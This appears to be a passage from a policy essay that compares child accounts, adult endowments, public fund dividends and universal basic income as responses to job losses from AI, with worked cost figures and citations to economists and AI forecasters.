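The best argument for a lump sum is that some useful things require a large payment upfront. Ackerman and Alstott imagine a 21-year-old who needs $20,000 to train as a mechanic. With a basic income of $4,800 a year, he would have to save every payment for more than four years. If the law forbade him to borrow against that income, he might go to a loan shark. His basic income would pay off a $20,000 loan in under six years at 10% interest, but would take almost ten years at 20%. Some people would therefore borrow despite the ban and end up poorer because of it.

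The main argument against a lump sum is that people can lose it. Van Parijs expects equal grants to produce unequal opportunities, because young people with good schooling, advice and contacts would use their stakes best. In the same volume, the political theorist Stuart White describes Rosa, who loses her stake in a casino and has to accept a badly paid job from an abusive employer. White argues that the abuse is wrong even though she caused her own poverty.

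Ackerman and Alstott would not let someone who wastes her stake starve, but they say she should work if she wants more than the minimum. This assumes she can find a job. If AI has replaced most of the work she could do, one mistake at 21 might leave her poor for life. White notes that sensible people can lose their stakes too, for example by paying for training that becomes obsolete, and rapid progress in AI makes this more likely. The case for letting people spend the whole stake is therefore weaker in the automated economy that these endowments are meant to prepare for.

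A complete ban on selling or borrowing against a stake turns it into an income. The owner may still have votes and legal title, and bears the market's ups and downs, but can no longer use the stake to pay for a mechanic's course. Some proposals compromise by limiting what people can buy. Gijs van Donselaar would replace the cash with a voucher for productive investments, according to a book review from BIEN, a network of basic income supporters. Ackerman and Alstott object that officials would have to make arbitrary decisions, such as approving a hair salon but not a street musician.

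### The timing problem

A Trump Account deposit for a child born in 2026 becomes available in January 2044, but AI could transform the labour market much sooner. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Elon Musk, quoted in Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years.

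These dates are uncertain. In August, even the member of Lifland's team who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace those researchers before 2029. Companies also take years to reorganise around a new technology, and robots may lag behind software. But even if AI could do all white-collar work by 2028 and mass job losses followed ten years later, the losses would still come six years before the 2026 deposits become available. Faster growth would make the accounts larger but not available any earlier. At a real return of 15% a year, $1,000 would grow to about $12,400 by 2044, enough to pay about $500 a year.

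Ackerman and Alstott see a political advantage in delaying the payout, because a government can promise young people a meaningful sum while spending little at first. They calculate that if the first-year cost of Britain's planned baby bonds had gone to a basic income instead, each working-age adult would have received only about $1.25 a month. But the delay also made the scheme easy to end.

### Four policies at the same cost

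Endowments can go to adults as well as newborns. Suppose the United States has $270 billion a year to spend for 26 years, enough to pay about 270 million adults a UBI of $1,000 a year. It could instead deposit $75,000 for every newborn, or build a public fund that pays out 4% of its value each year. Or it could borrow $5.4 trillion, give every current adult $20,000 of shares at once, and repay the loan over the 26 years at a real interest rate of 2%. The table assumes a real return of 5% on investments.

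| Policy | Newborn | 20-year-old | 45-year-old who has just lost a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child account | About $180,000 at 18 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Endowment for all adults | Nothing | $20,000 now | $20,000 now |
| Public fund dividend | About $785 a year at 18, then rising | About $40 in the first year and $200 in the fifth | About $40 in the first year and $200 in the fifth |
| UBI | $1,000 a year from 18 | $1,000 a year now | $1,000 a year now |

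A newborn does best with the child account because it concentrates the whole budget on 3.6 million children a year. At a 4% payout rate, $180,000 would pay about $7,200 a year, if the wait until 18 is not too long.

The 20-year-old could use the endowment to pay for the mechanic's course immediately, but would need 20 years of UBI payments to cover it. If the training proved useless, the endowment would be gone, while the UBI would keep coming. Regular cash matters particularly to someone with little work history. Unemployment insurance depends on having held a job, so many young people cannot count on it, the economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune (2026).

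For a 45-year-old who earned $60,000 a year, the endowment replaces four months' pay and the UBI about six days' pay. An account opened for a baby would not help this worker pay a mortgage. The economist Guy Standing argues in the volume by Ackerman and colleagues that grants given only to new adults let young workers accept lower wages and displace older ones.

The public fund would take about 23 years to pay more than the UBI, and a larger budget would not shorten this wait. A fund with the budget of Nayebi's $12,000 UBI, which is 12 times as large as the one in the table, would still pay only about $2,400 per adult in its fifth year. After ten years it would hold about $34 trillion, nearly half the value of the American stock market, and its purchases would probably have raised share prices and lowered returns. A fund that received $5.4 trillion of shares at the start, through a levy or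 donations, could pay each adult $800 in its first year.

Targeted help would do much more for the 45-year-old than any of these universal policies. If one adult in 20 lost their job, the same $270 billion would give each person who lost work $20,000 a year. But the government would have to decide who qualified, and a rule based on lost wages would exclude a 20-year-old who had never found a job.

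### Crashes, emergencies and other benefits

Companies often lay people off when share prices are low, so owners who lose their jobs may have to sell their shares then. If shares fell 40%, a $20,000 endowment would be worth $12,000. If the fall came just before an owner turned 18, a $180,000 account would be worth $108,000. A public fund can limit the fall in its dividend by basing it on the fund's average value over five years. If that value had been steady before the crash, the dividend would fall by only 8% in the first year, though it would keep falling if prices stayed low. A fixed UBI would not change, but tax revenue would probably drop and the government would have to borrow to keep paying it.

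In an emergency, an adult with shares can sell them within days. Someone with a UBI has to wait for the next payment, although Van Parijs argues that a secure income makes banks more willing to lend. A public fund provides nothing beyond its dividend, and a child account usually provides nothing before 18.

Existing benefit rules could cancel much of the gain for the poorest people. Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for elderly and disabled Americans with little money, has limited a single person's assets to $2,000 since 1989. A $20,000 endowment would disqualify its owner until they had spent most of it, unless Congress exempted the money. The programme also deducts most unearned income above $20 a month, so a UBI of $83 a month could leave a recipient only $20 a month better off. Alaska runs a programme to replace benefits that residents lose because of its dividend.

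A UBI is the simplest policy to run, since the government needs only an accurate list of adults and a way to pay them. A public fund also needs investment managers, but a large one can be very cheap to run. Norway's costs less than 0.1% of its value a year. Individual accounts need records that last for decades, and in Britain many owners have lost track of theirs.

Checking how people spend a grant adds to its cost. White suggests that recipients might accept a cost of 5 cents per dollar on a large grant but not 25 cents on a small one. Businesses are particularly hard to check, which helped persuade the British government not to restrict the use of its children's accounts.

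### Combining cash and capital

A government can pay cash now and build a fund at the same time. Suppose it splits the $270 billion equally, paying each adult $500 a year and investing the rest in the public fund. With a 4% payout, each adult would receive about $520 in the first year, $710 in the tenth and just over $1,000 in the twenty-third. People would give up nearly half of the full UBI at first. But if taxes for the programme stopped after 23 years, the fund could keep paying about $500 a year, while a UBI without a fund would end.

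Targeted help could cover some of the early gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, according to Hogg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Wage insurance that covered half the loss would pay $10,000 a year to a worker who moved from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one, but nothing to someone who found no job.

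A small American pilot already pays people who have lost jobs to AI. It gives former technology and marketing workers about $1,000 a month for a year, plus training and help finding work, according to *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Knight reports that Sam Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough. Altman suggests "universal basic compute", which would give people a share of computing power, as an alternative to a public wealth fund. Such a share may be a poor substitute for cash because the price of computing power could collapse as chips improve.

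White's combination gives individuals more choice. Each person would have £30,000 for education, a business or another approved investment, and could also draw up to £20,000 in cash over a working life, but no more than £8,000 in any year. The cash would need no means test or work test, so it could help after a layoff or a divorce. But it would last only two and a half years at the maximum rate, so it suits someone between jobs better than someone whose occupation has disappeared, who would also need a permanent payment.

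Any plan that builds a fund alongside cash payments also tempts governments to stop saving. In the example with equal shares, a government facing an election could almost double everyone's payment by cancelling that year's deposit. The fund would then barely grow, and future recipients would receive less. Alaska guarded against this by writing its minimum deposits into the state constitution.
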